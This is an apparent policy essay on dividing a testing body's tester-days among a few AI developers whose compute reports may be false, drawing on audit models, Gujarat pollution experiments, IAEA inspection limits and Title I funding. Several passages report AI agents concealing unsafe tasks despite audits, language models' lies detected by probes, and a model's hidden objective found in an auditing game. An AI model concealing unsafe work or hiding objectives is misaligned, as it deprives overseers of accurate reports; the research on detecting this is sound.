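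The US tax authority compares the wages people declare with what their employers report and audits discrepancies, so there is little point in lying about wages. In a model by Kleven, Kreiner and Saez, such third-party reports can keep tax returns honest even if audits are rare and penalties are low. For compute, the nearest equivalent to employers' reports would be records from cloud companies.

A government may also be able to make its audit policy credible by delegating it. In the model in *Delegation as Commitment* (Mookherjee 1989), the government hands audit policy to a manager and pays the manager according to publicly visible totals. This achieves as much as a perfectly binding promise, although a direct promise based on the same totals would not. The basis for pay matters, because if a testing body rewarded its staff for each false report they found, they would neglect the routine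 checks of honest developers that keep the threat of audits credible.

### When everyone lies at once

When checks on several developers come from one budget, the developers also affect each other's chances of being caught. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) models a large population of people who claim benefits. Each person belongs to a category, higher categories pay more, and anyone can claim a category that isn't theirs. The auditor commits to a policy in advance. The penalty for a false claim is at least as large as the payment, so nobody would lie if an audit were certain.

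Several patterns of behaviour may be stable under the same policy, meaning that nobody gains by changing their own claim. Das and colleagues assume, as a precaution, that people settle on the stable pattern that is worst for the auditor, so that their guarantees hold in the worst case. They don't claim to have found that people behave this way.

The paper identifies a critical audit budget of n × β audits, where n is the number of people and β is the extra payment for the top category over the next one down, divided by the penalty for falsely claiming the top category. If the budget is at or below this level, everyone claiming the top category is a stable pattern, whatever the auditor's policy. When everyone claims the same category, each person's chance of an audit is at most the budget divided by n, which is too small to make honesty worthwhile.

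If developers want less testing, the order is reversed, and they are tempted to report the lowest compute category. Suppose the five developers report themselves as either "large" or "small", and only E is actually small. A large developer saves 2 million euros by reporting "small", and the penalty for this false report is 20 million euros. β is then 0.1, and the critical budget is half a check a year.

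Suppose now that the testing body makes two checks every five years, or 0.4 a year, choosing at random among the developers that report "small". If all five report "small", each has an 8% chance of being checked in a given year. The expected penalty is 1.6 million euros, so lying is profitable. If the others are honest and only A considers lying, A would share the checks with E alone. Its annual chance of being checked would be 20% and its expected penalty 4 million euros, so it is better off being honest. Both patterns are stable under the same budget and penalty, so the model can't be used to predict which one would occur.

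A body with only five developers could easily run more than half a check a year, but the critical budget becomes a serious obstacle when penalties are weak. If the penalty were 2.5 million euros instead of 20 million, the body would need more than four checks a year for five developers. Das and colleagues give two examples that show the range of real penalties. China fines unlicensed exporters five to ten times their illicit turnover, whereas Virginia makes drivers who evade a toll pay the toll and a fee of up to $100.

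A small change in the chance of an audit can also have a large effect. In a two-category example from Das and colleagues, everyone lies if the chance is below 25%, and everyone is honest if it is above. But exceeding the critical budget doesn't guarantee honesty. Das and colleagues look for the policy that is best for the auditor, who receives the penalties as income. That policy sometimes tolerates lies that would cost too much to prevent. A testing body needs accurate reports and probably wouldn't keep the fines, so the critical budget applies to it better than the recommended policies do.

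An audit in the model only has to show that a claim is false, without establishing the truth. This suits compute reports, because a check on a developer may often achieve no more than that. However, the model's audits never make mistakes, and its honest people never misstate their category by accident. If checks on compute wrongly accused honest developers now and then, the body couldn't use very harsh penalties. Das and colleagues leave imperfect audits, and groups with a limited number of members, to future work.

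Real participants also might not find the equilibrium. In simulations in *Learning to Report Unsafe Tasks in a Multi-Agent Game* (Casheekar and Tangirala, 2026), AI agents often kept concealing unsafe tasks even though audits had made reporting them the most rewarding policy.

### A handful of large developers

Most of these models assume so many agents that no single one affects the outcome. *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity* (Brzustowski and Erlanson, 2024) is closer to the testing body's situation. In its model, a principal divides something among a limited number of agents, each of whom wants as much as possible, and can audit only some of them. The best mechanism combines targeted random audits with deliberate departures from the ideal division. Developers may want less testing rather than more, so the result would have to be reversed. But the departures reduce differences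 in treatment, so agents gain less by lying, and this reasoning probably applies to testing too. Compared with the proportional rule, the square-root rule has the same effect.

When the testing budget is fixed, a developer that understates its compute shifts testing onto its rivals. Those rivals therefore have a reason to want it checked, and they may know quite a lot about its chips and staff. The models leave out this source of information. They also leave out an odd effect of the power rule, under which errors shared by all developers cancel out. If five companies all understated their compute by the same factor, none would gain, but if four understated and one reported honestly, the honest company would get more testing than it should.

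Repeated reports help the testing body decide which developers to check. *Optimal auditing and insurance in a dynamic model of tax compliance* (Ravikumar and Zhang, 2012) models people who start with a low income and at some random point move permanently to a high one, which they can hide. Under the best policy in the model, the tax authority starts auditing people only after they have reported a low income for long enough. Developers' compute also tends to grow, so the testing body might look more closely at a developer that has reported the same modest figure for several years.

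It could also set a separate cut-off for each developer, based on its past reports and on outside estimates. A report of 20 units might then be suspicious from A but normal from B. Tax agencies do something similar by industry. According to a description cited by DiGregorio and Paradisi (2022), agencies in Australia, Germany, New Zealand and the United States audit taxpayers whose accounting ratios fall outside the usual range for their sector.

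Having few developers weakens the body's position in other ways. Each developer is important enough to bargain, and under voluntary arrangements each can withdraw its cooperation. A penalty that the body would hesitate to impose on one of its five developers counts for little in the deterrence condition. On the other hand, the same company will need the body's trust again next year, so it may lose more from a damaged reputation than it would gain from any single evasion. None of the models measures the net effect.

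### Published rules and secret ones

A testing body must also decide how much of its allocation formula to reveal. If it publishes the formula, a developer can work out in advance how many tester-days a given report will bring, and arrange its training runs to stay just below a threshold. Casper and colleagues quote the economist Jón Danielsson: "Any statistical relationship will break down when used for policy purposes." If the testing body keeps the formula secret, the developer has no precise threshold to aim for.

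The American tax authority used both approaches in the 1980s, publishing a rule that was hard to evade and hiding one that people could have gamed. Everyone knew that it would compare wages with employers' reports. For other items, it carried out 50,000 random and extremely thorough audits every two or three years, and used the results to build a formula that scored all other tax returns. According to Caltech, it kept this formula a closely guarded secret.

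Theory gives some support to publishing audit rules. DiGregorio and Paradisi note that disclosing a threshold generally raises the most tax if the authority can commit to it and taxpayers don't mind risk. If taxpayers dislike risk, uncertainty about the rule may make them more careful. Australia, Greece, Mexico, France and Israel disclose only some of their audit rules.

A published rule is also easier to contest. A developer can recalculate its share, point out a wrong figure, or show that a competitor in the same position got less testing. Under a discretionary system, it would have to trust the body to divide testing fairly, and companies on good terms with the testers might get gentler treatment without anyone being able to prove it. This matters more when the testers depend on developers for access. With five developers, secrecy may not last long, because after a few years each can estimate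 the exponent from its reports and the number of testing days it received.

The body has a stronger case for publishing its allocation formula than for publishing its choice of whom to check. Under any power rule except equal shares, developers know that a lower report means less testing even without seeing the exponent, so hiding the exponent protects little. A dishonest developer would gain much more from knowing in advance which records the body will examine and when.

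## Experiments on auditors, inspections and testing effort

The calculations above assume diminishing returns to testing, and most of the models assume that checkers honestly report what they find. Experiments offer some evidence on both assumptions. One measured how much simulated auditors of AI models gain from extra resources. Two others were in the Indian state of Gujarat, where economists worked with the pollution regulator to change how often inspectors visited factories and who hired the factories' auditors.

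### What access, queries and compute are worth

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained a small neural network, called a probe, to carry out audits in place of a human. They then varied the probe's access, data and compute. Access is how much information from inside the audited model the probe can use. At the lowest level it gets only the model's answers, then also the numerical scores behind them, and then the model's hidden layers, which hold the intermediate steps of its calculation. Data is the number of queries the auditor can make. Compute is the size of the probe.

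They did this for three tasks. In the first, the probe estimated a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. In the second, it was used to check whether a dishonest developer had swapped the model's real response for its response to another input. In the third, it was used to identify lies told by language models. Goyal and colleagues scored the last two tasks by the chance that the probe rates a random dishonest response as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

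| | Fairness gap | Swapped responses | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | 4 language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| Number of queries | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | Up to 1,400 for each classifier | Between 100 and 3,000 transcripts for each language model |
| Probe size in parameters | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | 1,200 to 30,000 |
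| Gain from more access | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 | Score rises by about 0.19 in all | 0.13 from the first hidden layer, 0.01 or less from each further one |
| Gain from more queries | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10 with larger probes | Little beyond about 100 queries | 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them |
| Gain from a larger probe | Error falls by 0.02 to 0.10 | Rarely any, except over the very smallest | At most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts |

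Which resource helps an auditor most depends on the task. A fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so an auditor who sees only outputs can measure it well with enough queries. With swapped responses, however, the probe did no better than guessing when it had only the model's yes-or-no answers, no matter how many queries it made. In the deadline model, this would mean that k, the chance of finding the problem on any given day, is zero.

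In detecting lies, more transcripts could partly make up for a lack of access to hidden layers. On average, 3,000 transcripts without hidden layers gave a score of 0.90, 100 transcripts with one hidden layer gave 0.92, and 3,000 transcripts with one hidden layer gave 0.98. Results varied by model. From the reply text alone, the probe scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral, where extra transcripts could fully replace the hidden layers. A testing body that set its access requirements using one company's model could easily get them wrong for another's.

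These figures allow a rough check of the delay model. Without hidden layers, 30 times as many transcripts raised the score from about 0.73 to 0.90, so the gap to a perfect score shrank from 0.27 to 0.10. If the gap were proportional to 1/x, as losses are in the delay model, it would have shrunk to less than 0.01. With one hidden layer, it shrank from 0.08 to 0.02. Both results fit a gap proportional to 1/x^c, with c about 0.3 without hidden layers and about 0.4 with one.

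If losses fall with testing effort in the same way, the best exponent for the power rule is a = b/(1 + c) instead of b/2. For b = 1 that is between 0.7 and 0.8, about halfway between the square-root rule and the proportional rule. Returns fall more slowly, so it makes sense to concentrate more effort where the harm would be greatest. In the worked example, an exponent of 0.75 would give A 419 tester-days and E 75. This weakens the case for treating the square-root rule as the default, but it is no basis for choosing an exponent, because the evidence is about detection scores and transcripts rather than harm and days of work.

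### Why days are an incomplete measure

If two developers each get 200 tester-days, the testers could still learn far more at the one that lets them see inside its models. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach were short of both time and access. According to Goyal and colleagues, they had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. Goyal and colleagues also cite a 2025 auditing game in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not.

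Goyal and colleagues recommend that rules for audits specify access, data and compute together for each kind of audit. A testing body that budgets in tester-days could at least record all three alongside the days. The experiment suggests that extra days would make up for restricted access when testers are looking for fairness gaps, but only partly for lies and not at all for swapped responses. Bargaining for a little more access may be a better use of the testers' time. In lie detection, nearly all the benefit came from the hidden layer closest to the output, and a developer may find it easier to give access to one layer than to the whole model.

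More effort of the same kind can also fail to help. Goyal and colleagues trained their lie-detecting probes on one type of lie, in which the model was told to deceive, then tested them on others. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and on one of the new types it was close to chance. Beyond about 560 transcripts, more training data made the probes better at recognising familiar lies but slightly worse at recognising new ones. In the delay and deadline models, every extra day helps at least a little. If human testers also focus too much on the problems they already know, going from 400 to 500 days of the same tests on one developer could add very little.

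Most of the models in this experiment are much simpler than frontier AI. The classifiers in the first two tasks take five input numbers and have 865 parameters each. The third task used real language models, but the lies came from a benchmark. A probe can't change its approach halfway through, as a person would, and other audit methods might do better with the same resources. The main plots show the best of 64 runs for each combination, which a real auditor could not have picked beforehand. The differences between tasks are probably more reliable than any particular score.

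### Twice as many inspections

The first Gujarat experiment tested whether more inspections would reduce pollution. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's Pollution Control Board and doubled the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of plants. Because the extra inspections were assigned at random, officials could not direct them to the plants they suspected most. The *Supplement to “The Value of Regulatory Discretion”* (2018) reports a sample of 960 plants, split evenly between treatment and control groups. In the year before the experiment, both groups averaged about 1.2 inspections per plant, and around 40% of plants received fewer than the rules prescribed.

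The extra inspections had little effect. At plants without them, 59.5% of pollution readings in the final survey were within the legal limit. Doubling the inspection rate raised this share by about 2.5 percentage points (standard error 2.4), and average pollution hardly changed. These figures exclude the effect of a reminder letter that the researchers sent to some plants, which also made no significant difference. Duflo and colleagues also found no significant effect on the share of readings below several multiples of the limit. Perhaps a few plants slightly over the limit came under it, while heavy polluters continued as before.

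Duflo and colleagues suspect that the extra visits went to the wrong plants. Random inspections found fewer extreme violators than the inspections officials chose, and the board reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations. But the supplement's figures imply that officials took no action about 70% of the time even when a reading was more than five times the limit. Companies have little reason to change if inspections have no consequences, so weak follow-up may explain part of the result.

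The experiment measured how plants behaved after inspections, whereas the delay and deadline models count the problems that testers find, so a testing body can't conclude that doubling its effort would achieve equally little. A tester who finds a dangerous ability in an AI model has learned something valuable even if the developer does nothing at first. But if nobody acts on the findings, the harm continues, and the delay and deadline models overstate the value of extra testing days.

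### What the inspectors' judgement was worth

Duflo and colleagues built a model of the regulator's decisions to separate the effect of more inspections from the effect of choosing plants at random, and used the experiment to estimate the model's main quantities. In the model, the regulator receives an imperfect signal of each plant's pollution and sends its inspectors where they will reduce pollution most. They estimate that half the plants would get less than one inspection a year, while those the regulator expected to be dirtiest might get ten.

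Simulations with this model suggest that inspections chosen by the regulator reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections. Duflo and colleagues still describe the regulator's information as poor, and find that better monitoring would lower emissions.

This is a reason for a testing body to use compute reports despite their errors. Sending inspectors at random resembles giving every developer an equal share of testing, and inspections guided by a poor signal did three times better. But the board formed its own view of which plants were dirty, whereas developers supply their own compute figures and have a reason to distort them, so the same gain might not follow.

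The estimate also depends on the assumption that the regulator was trying to reduce pollution. If officials had been lenient with well-connected companies, a model like this would not count the full harm. The factor of three comes from a simulation, while the randomized experiment showed only that the extra visits had a small effect and turned up fewer extreme violators.

The numbers would be different with five developers. Gujarat's inspectors could skip many plants for a year and return repeatedly to the worst ones. The board inspected one plant described in the supplement four times and issued it two closure orders in about nine months, as it checked whether the plant's new equipment worked. A testing body would be unlikely to skip a frontier developer for a year, so it has less to gain from choosing which developers to visit. It can still use judgement about where to look within each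 company and whether to return after a fix.

An agency overseeing five AI companies could not repeat the Gujarat experiment, because five are far too few for a random comparison. It could run a smaller version by choosing at random some of the records or model versions it examines. Comparing these with the ones its staff pick would give it some idea of whether the staff's picks are worse than average. The Gujarat board could not have known this about its own picks without the random visits.

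### Auditors who depend on the companies they audit

The second experiment studied auditors' honesty. Since 1996, many of Gujarat's more polluting plants have had to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, whom the plant chooses and pays. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found these reports very unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

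The researchers compared the auditors' readings with those of independent engineers who measured the same pollutants at the same plants. Under the existing system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. For suspended particles, an air pollutant, they reported 7% of plants as above the limit, while the engineers found 59%. The false readings tended to fall just below the limit. Auditors put 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the engineers put only 19% there.

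Gujarat already had rules against this. An audit team could audit at most 15 plants a year, an audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could withdraw the certificate of an auditor who filed false reports. These rules evidently had little effect while hardly anyone checked the auditors' work.

The experiment covered 473 plants, and 233 of them used a new auditing system for two years. The researchers assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The auditors knew what share would be repeated, but not which readings. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter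 35,000.

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems and reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so it is unlikely that the experiment had simply attracted more honest auditors. Some cheating continued at the plants under the new rules, where auditors put 39% of readings for suspended particles just below the limit, while the engineers found only 14% there.

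Duflo and colleagues couldn't tell which part of the package mattered most, because every treated plant got all of it. Higher pay alone seems unlikely to explain the results, because the new system paid auditors 21,000 rupees more than the old one, and they estimate that an auditor who had not been measuring at all would have to spend 26,000 rupees more to do the job properly. Reported pollution at treated plants jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but their auditors all started on it at the same time, so there was no random comparison.

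The plants' average pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old system. Most of the drop came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. This estimate depends partly on a few control plants with extremely high readings. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the effect to 0.11 standard deviations, though there are good reasons to think the high readings were real.

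The two experiments ran at the same time in the same state. Doubling inspections had almost no effect on average pollution, while more honest audits reduced it. The comparison is only suggestive, because the experiments covered different mixes of plants and the audit reform was a larger change than the extra inspections. It fits the idea that the regulator lacked reliable information more than it lacked inspections.

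### Checking the people who check compute reports

A developer that chooses and pays the firm that verifies its compute report would recreate the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. The testing body could instead assign the verifier, pay it a fixed fee from a common fund, and have someone else repeat part of the work. Suppose verifying one developer's report takes ten tester-days. Verifying five reports would take 50 tester-days, and repeating a fifth of the work would add ten. The total of 60 tester-days would be 6% of the budget in the worked example.

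With five reports a year, rechecking one whole report would leave four verifiers unchecked. It would be better to recheck a fifth of the items in every report, such as the chip-hours for one training phase or the token count for another. The body could publish the percentage and keep the choice of items secret until the verifier had finished, as the researchers in Gujarat did.

A second verifier would catch a first one who skipped the work or was too lenient, but would be less effective against a developer that forged its records. The engineers in Gujarat could return to a chimney within days and take a new sample, but nobody can measure a training run again once it is over. The second verifier would often have to rely on the same logs as the first, unless a cloud company or another outside source kept its own.

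A similar system for AI would also do little about training runs that developers never declare. In each year of the experiment, about 30% of the plants filed no audit report, some because they disputed that the rule applied to them, and the new system did not significantly change that share.

Signs of cheating would also differ between a threshold rule and a power rule. In Gujarat, the cluster of readings just below the limit revealed the false reports once the engineers had taken their own measurements. A threshold rule for compute could produce a similar cluster, but that would not prove that anyone had lied, because a developer can really stop training just short of the threshold. A power rule has no threshold, so false reports would probably be spread out and harder to notice.

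Random assignment is also harder with few verifiers. The experiment by Duflo and colleagues included 42 audit firms in the first year and 34 in the second. Far fewer organisations can examine a frontier developer, and several of those already have agreements with OpenAI. A bonus for the more accurate half of the auditors makes sense with dozens of firms, but with four it would mostly reward luck, so a fixed standard of accuracy would suit a small group better.

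The Gujarat plants had good reason to respond to honest audits. The regulator had caused about one in ten of them to lose water or electricity at least once in the year before the study. A voluntary testing body has no such power, so it shouldn't expect honest compute reports by themselves to make developers any safer. But even if developers don't respond, it can use the corrected figures immediately to reassign its own testers.

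## Inspection and funding formulas already in use

Field experiments like the ones in Gujarat are rare, and most of the long-run evidence on allocation formulas comes from agencies that have used one for decades, such as nuclear inspectors, education departments and the regulators of company auditors. None of these agencies set out to compare formulas, and some rely on figures that are much harder to disguise than training compute. But their records show what happens when an agency applies a rule to noisy figures year after year, and how people react when a correction would leave them worse off. The calculations so far leave out both of these effects.

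### Nuclear inspectors and the square root

States without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty have to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that their nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The basis for negotiating these agreements is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). Its paragraph 80 limits how much routine inspection a state has to accept, and for some plants the limit follows a square root. If a plant handles plutonium, or uranium enriched above 5%, the maximum number of inspector-days a year is

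30 × √E

or 450, whichever is larger. E is the amount of nuclear material that the plant holds or the amount that passes through it in a year, again whichever is larger.

The unit of E, the "effective kilogram", partly accounts for how dangerous the material is. A kilogram of plutonium counts as one. Uranium enriched to 1% or more counts as its weight times the square of its enrichment, so 1,000 kg enriched to 20% counts as 40 effective kilograms, and the same weight enriched to 90% counts as 810. Training compute has no such adjustment, so an operation used to train a model for designing proteins counts the same as one used to train a model for writing advertisements.

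A plant with 400 kg of plutonium has a ceiling of 30 × √400, or 600 inspector-days, which is two inspectors each working the 300 days that the document defines as a year. A plant with four times as much plutonium has a ceiling of 1,200 days. If the first plant under-declared its plutonium by 30%, its ceiling would fall by 16%, to 502 days. If it declared only a third of its plutonium, the formula would give 346 days, but the minimum would keep the ceiling at 450.

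The minimum applies to every such plant with less than 225 effective kilograms, so a false declaration within that range doesn't change the ceiling. But at five effective kilograms or less, a plant gets at most one routine inspection a year. An operator close to that line has far more to gain from a small understatement than the operator of a large plant does.

### Why a ceiling is not an allocation

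The formula sets ceilings to protect states from too much inspection. No plant is guaranteed 600 days, and the ceilings don't have to add up to the IAEA's budget, so one plant's false declaration doesn't affect another plant's ceiling. Under the power rule, by contrast, every error moves testing days between competitors.

Below the ceiling, the IAEA document leaves the amount of inspection to judgement, guided by a list of criteria. Several criteria concern the quality of the state's own figures: how promptly it reports, whether its reports agree with the Agency's independent checks, and how much material it can't account for. A state with reliable accounts can expect less frequent inspections. The EU's AI Office similarly asks more of the providers it knows least about.

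Nuclear inspectors also spend much of their time checking the figure that sets the ceiling. They compare reports with records, measure the material, and put seals and cameras on stores. A tester who looks for dangerous abilities in an AI model learns almost nothing about whether the developer reported its compute correctly, so a testing body has to pay for verification separately.

If a state's information is inadequate, the IAEA can carry out special inspections that don't count towards the ceiling, though it normally needs the state's agreement for access to extra places. It can also carry out some routine inspections without notice, on the principle of random sampling. Both provisions limit what an operator gains from knowing the formula.

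The formula's main weakness is that it covers only declared material. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while its declared sites were under safeguards. The IAEA has since moved towards judging each state as a whole, using satellite images, trade data and other outside information, and it plans inspections around the ways that state could plausibly get a weapon. Some governments, including Russia's, objected that this gave the Agency too much room for subjective judgement. A formula based on the square root of declared plutonium is at least easy to defend as equal treatment. A body that tests AI developers would face the same choice between a formula and judgement, because a formula based on reported compute cannot account for unreported training runs.

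### School grants and the poverty estimates behind them

Title I grants, which help American school districts educate disadvantaged children, come closer to a true allocation. The Congressional Research Service's *Determining Grants Under Title I-A of the Elementary and Secondary Education Act* (2026) puts the budget at $18.4 billion for fiscal year 2026. The Department of Education calculates a maximum grant for each district, mostly from the number of children in poor families and the state's spending per pupil, then scales the grants down to fit the budget. Since the budget is fixed, an error in one district's count changes what the others receive.

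Title I school funding depends partly on the number of poor children in each district. The Census Bureau estimates that number, so districts have no direct way to misreport it. Title I therefore shows how honest errors in the data affect funding, but it has little bearing on deliberate misreporting.

Congress created four formulas, and their results are added together. Two of them pay more per child where poor children are numerous or make up a large share of pupils. This resembles an exponent above 1 in the power rule, while the nuclear formula uses 1/2. Each was a political decision about how much concentration of need or danger should count, and neither shows which exponent a testing body should choose.

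Each formula also has a threshold. For a basic grant, a district needs at least 10 eligible children, who must make up more than 2% of its school-age population. For a concentration grant, it needs more than 6,500 eligible children or a share above 15%. A district that falls below the concentration threshold loses only that grant, a milder effect than that of the single cutoff in the earlier example with five developers.

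### What noise does to a threshold

Near a threshold, random errors make eligibility a matter of chance. Zaslavsky and Schirm (2002), in *Interactions Between Survey Estimates and Federal Funding Formulas*, simulated a rule that pays an area its estimated need if the estimate is above 1 and nothing if it is below 1. They drew 20,000 random estimates for each case and averaged the payments. The table gives the average payment to areas with four levels of true need.

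| Standard deviation of the error | True need 1.3 | True need 1.1 | True need 0.9 | True need 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.30 | 1.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1.30 | 0.95 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| 0.25 | 1.20 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 1.11 | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.36 |

With an error of 0.25, an area just above the line loses about a quarter of its money on average, and an area just below it gets 0.40 when it should get nothing. Averaged over many years, funding rises gradually around the threshold, but in any single year an area still gets everything or nothing. How gradual the rise is depends on the measurement error for that area. Zaslavsky and Schirm find it hard to imagine a reason for paying an area more because a survey measured it less precisely. If a formula's designers want a smooth transition, they should write one into the formula.

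Compute reports would not even average out like this, because a developer that is slightly above the threshold and wants less testing can report a figure just below it every year. Only honest developers near the threshold would have their level of testing decided by chance.

A recent example with far more money at stake is SNAP, the main American food aid programme. Under new rules, states will pay a share of benefits that depends on their payment error rate, the proportion of benefits they pay out incorrectly. According to *How Fixing SNAP's Payment Error Rate Formula Would Change State Cost Shares*, from the think tank AEI, a state pays nothing if its error rate is below 6%, 5% of benefits if the rate is at least 6% but below 8%, 10% if it is at least 8% but below 10%, and 15% if it is 10% or above.

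States' SNAP error rates are estimated from small samples of cases. According to The Hamilton Project's *The SNAP state cost shift policy leaves the program's existence to chance*, an estimate of 8.5% can't be reliably distinguished from one of 7.1% or 10.9%. A state that distributes $1 billion in benefits would owe $50 million at 7.1%, $100 million at 8.5% and $150 million at 10.9%.

The bands also have a strange exception. A state whose error rate was above 13.33% in the 2025 fiscal year can delay paying until at least 2029. As AEI points out, correcting a state's error rate upwards could reduce its share in 2028 from 15% to nothing. Presumably Congress wanted to spare the states with the biggest problems. But any rule that rewards a worse figure gives people a reason to produce one, and exceptions added late to a formula can easily create such a rule.

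### The hold-harmless ratchet

Districts plan their budgets a year ahead, so sudden cuts do damage. Title I therefore has a "hold-harmless" clause, under which a district keeps at least 85%, 90% or 95% of the previous year's grant, with a higher percentage where more children are poor. For concentration grants, the protection lasts four years after a district stops being eligible.

When the estimates are noisy, these clauses gradually push the average grant above the correct level, because an overestimate raises a district's grant at once, while an underestimate can lower it only a little.

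The effect is easy to calculate for a full hold-harmless clause, under which a grant can never fall. After two years, the district keeps the larger of two estimates. The larger of two numbers equals their average plus half the gap between them. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the average is correct in the long run, and the gap has a standard deviation of σ√2 and an average size of 2σ/√π. The district therefore gains, on average,

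σ / √π ≈ 0.56σ

It would gain 0.85σ after three years, 1.16σ after five and 1.54σ after ten, even though its true need never changed.

Suppose two developers have the same compute, but their reporting errors have standard deviations of 5% and 30%. If a testing body always used the higher of the last two reports, it would overstate the first developer's compute by 3% on average and the second's by 17%. With a fixed budget, this would move testing from the developer with good records to the one with bad records. That might be desirable, but it would be accidental and hard for the testing body to see.

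A partial clause has a smaller effect. In simulations by Zaslavsky and Schirm with an 80% clause, a true need of 1 and errors with a standard deviation of 0.25, the average grant was 5.7% too high by the fourth year. The clause does more harm when combined with a threshold, because once a chance overestimate puts an area above the threshold, its funding declines only gradually, even if every later estimate is below the threshold.

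Some programmes make eligibility permanent. The National Academies' *Statistical Issues in Allocating Funds by Formula* (2003) describes federal AIDS grants to metropolitan areas with at least 500,000 people and more than 2,000 reported cases over five years. An area that qualified once stayed eligible. Suppose a noisy measure gives an area that shouldn't qualify a 10% chance of qualifying each year. If the errors are independent from year to year, the area has a 65% chance of qualifying at least once in ten years.

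Zaslavsky and Schirm prefer to steady the grants with a moving average. Averaging three independent years cuts the variance of the error to a third. In their simulations, it limited sudden drops about as well as an 80% hold-harmless clause and did not favour areas with noisy data. However, the average lags behind real changes. Weighting the years 1, 0.7 and 0.49, starting with the most recent, reduces this lag and keeps almost all of the steadiness.

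The delay would matter more for AI developers than for school districts, because the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year. After two years of such growth, an equally weighted three-year average is 44% of the current figure. If every developer grew at that rate, the error would cancel out under a power rule. But a developer that grew tenfold each year would have an average of 37% of its current figure, so the proportional rule would give it less than its share while it was catching up with the leaders.

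A hold-harmless clause helps a testing body by limiting how quickly a developer can reduce its testing through underreporting compute. Suppose that A in the worked example reports only a third of its compute. Under the proportional rule with an 80% clause, A would get 400 days of testing in the first year instead of 250, then 320 in the second and 256 in the third. If harm grows with the square of compute, the excess loss in the first year would be 4% instead of 33%. The slower decline gives the testing body some time to find out whether A's compute really fell.

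School districts want more money, so they seek clauses that protect them from cuts. Developers that find testing a burden would probably seek the opposite, a limit on how much their testing can rise in one year. Testing could then fall faster than it could rise, and the developers with the least reliable reports would end up with less testing than they should have.

### How much money goes to the wrong place

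*Policy Impacts of Statistical Uncertainty and Privacy* (Steed et al., Science, 2022) estimated what errors in the poverty data cost school districts. Nobody knows the true number of poor children in each district, so the study started with the official estimates, added random errors of about the size the Census Bureau considers plausible, and ran the Title I formula on the result. It repeated this 1,000 times.

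On average, ordinary data errors caused underfunded districts to lose about $1.06 billion in total. The paper mainly studied a privacy technique that adds deliberate noise to census data. Much of the public argument had been about this noise, but it raised the loss by only about 5%. The errors also fell particularly hard on marginalised groups, and the researchers found that changing the formula could reduce this disparity.

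The total depends heavily on how one models the errors. Cui, Gong and colleagues, in *Technical Comment on “Policy impacts of statistical uncertainty and privacy”*, objected that the simulation treated each official estimate as the best guess of the truth. An unusually high estimate is probably too high and an unusually low one too low, so a better guess lies closer to a common baseline. They tried two standard corrections. One again gave $1.06 billion, and the other gave $2.39 billion. Steed, Acquisti and colleagues (2023), in *Response to comment on Policy impacts of statistical uncertainty and privacy*, accepted the proposal as a valuable improvement.

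Two respectable methods therefore give estimates that differ by more than a factor of two, even with data from one of the world's best statistical agencies, which publishes limits on its own errors. Nobody has comparable information on the errors in compute reports, so a testing body should distrust any precise estimate of how much of its testing it misdirects.

The total dollars misplaced also doesn't measure the harm done, because misplaced grants, like the misplaced tester-days in the worked example, may do nearly as much good where they end up.

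### Company auditors and the hundredth client

The United States uses a threshold to decide how often to inspect the auditors of public companies. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002, inspects audit firms on a schedule set by federal law (*15 USC 7214*). It inspects a firm every year if the firm regularly audits more than 100 issuers, which are mostly companies with publicly traded securities, and at least every three years otherwise. The PCAOB's *Section 4. Inspections* applies the annual requirement to firms that audited more than 100 issuers in the previous calendar year, and its *2026 Inspection Procedures* use the same threshold.

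One extra client can thus triple the minimum number of inspections. A firm could turn a client away to stay below the threshold, but it would have trouble lying about its client count, because companies publish their auditors' reports. A compute threshold would depend on a figure that only the developer knows well, which is the main reason not to infer too much from the rule's survival.

Six large firms currently meet the annual requirement, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026). They are probably so much larger than the rest that few firms ever come near the threshold.

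*The Unintended Consequences of the Frequency of PCAOB Inspection* compares small and midsize audit firms inspected annually with others inspected every three years. Auditors inspected annually made more rigorous decisions. The study concludes that the two frequencies may have created two tiers of audit quality and audit fees. Clients of a firm just below the threshold for annual inspection may be getting a cheaper and weaker audit for a reason unrelated to their own risks.

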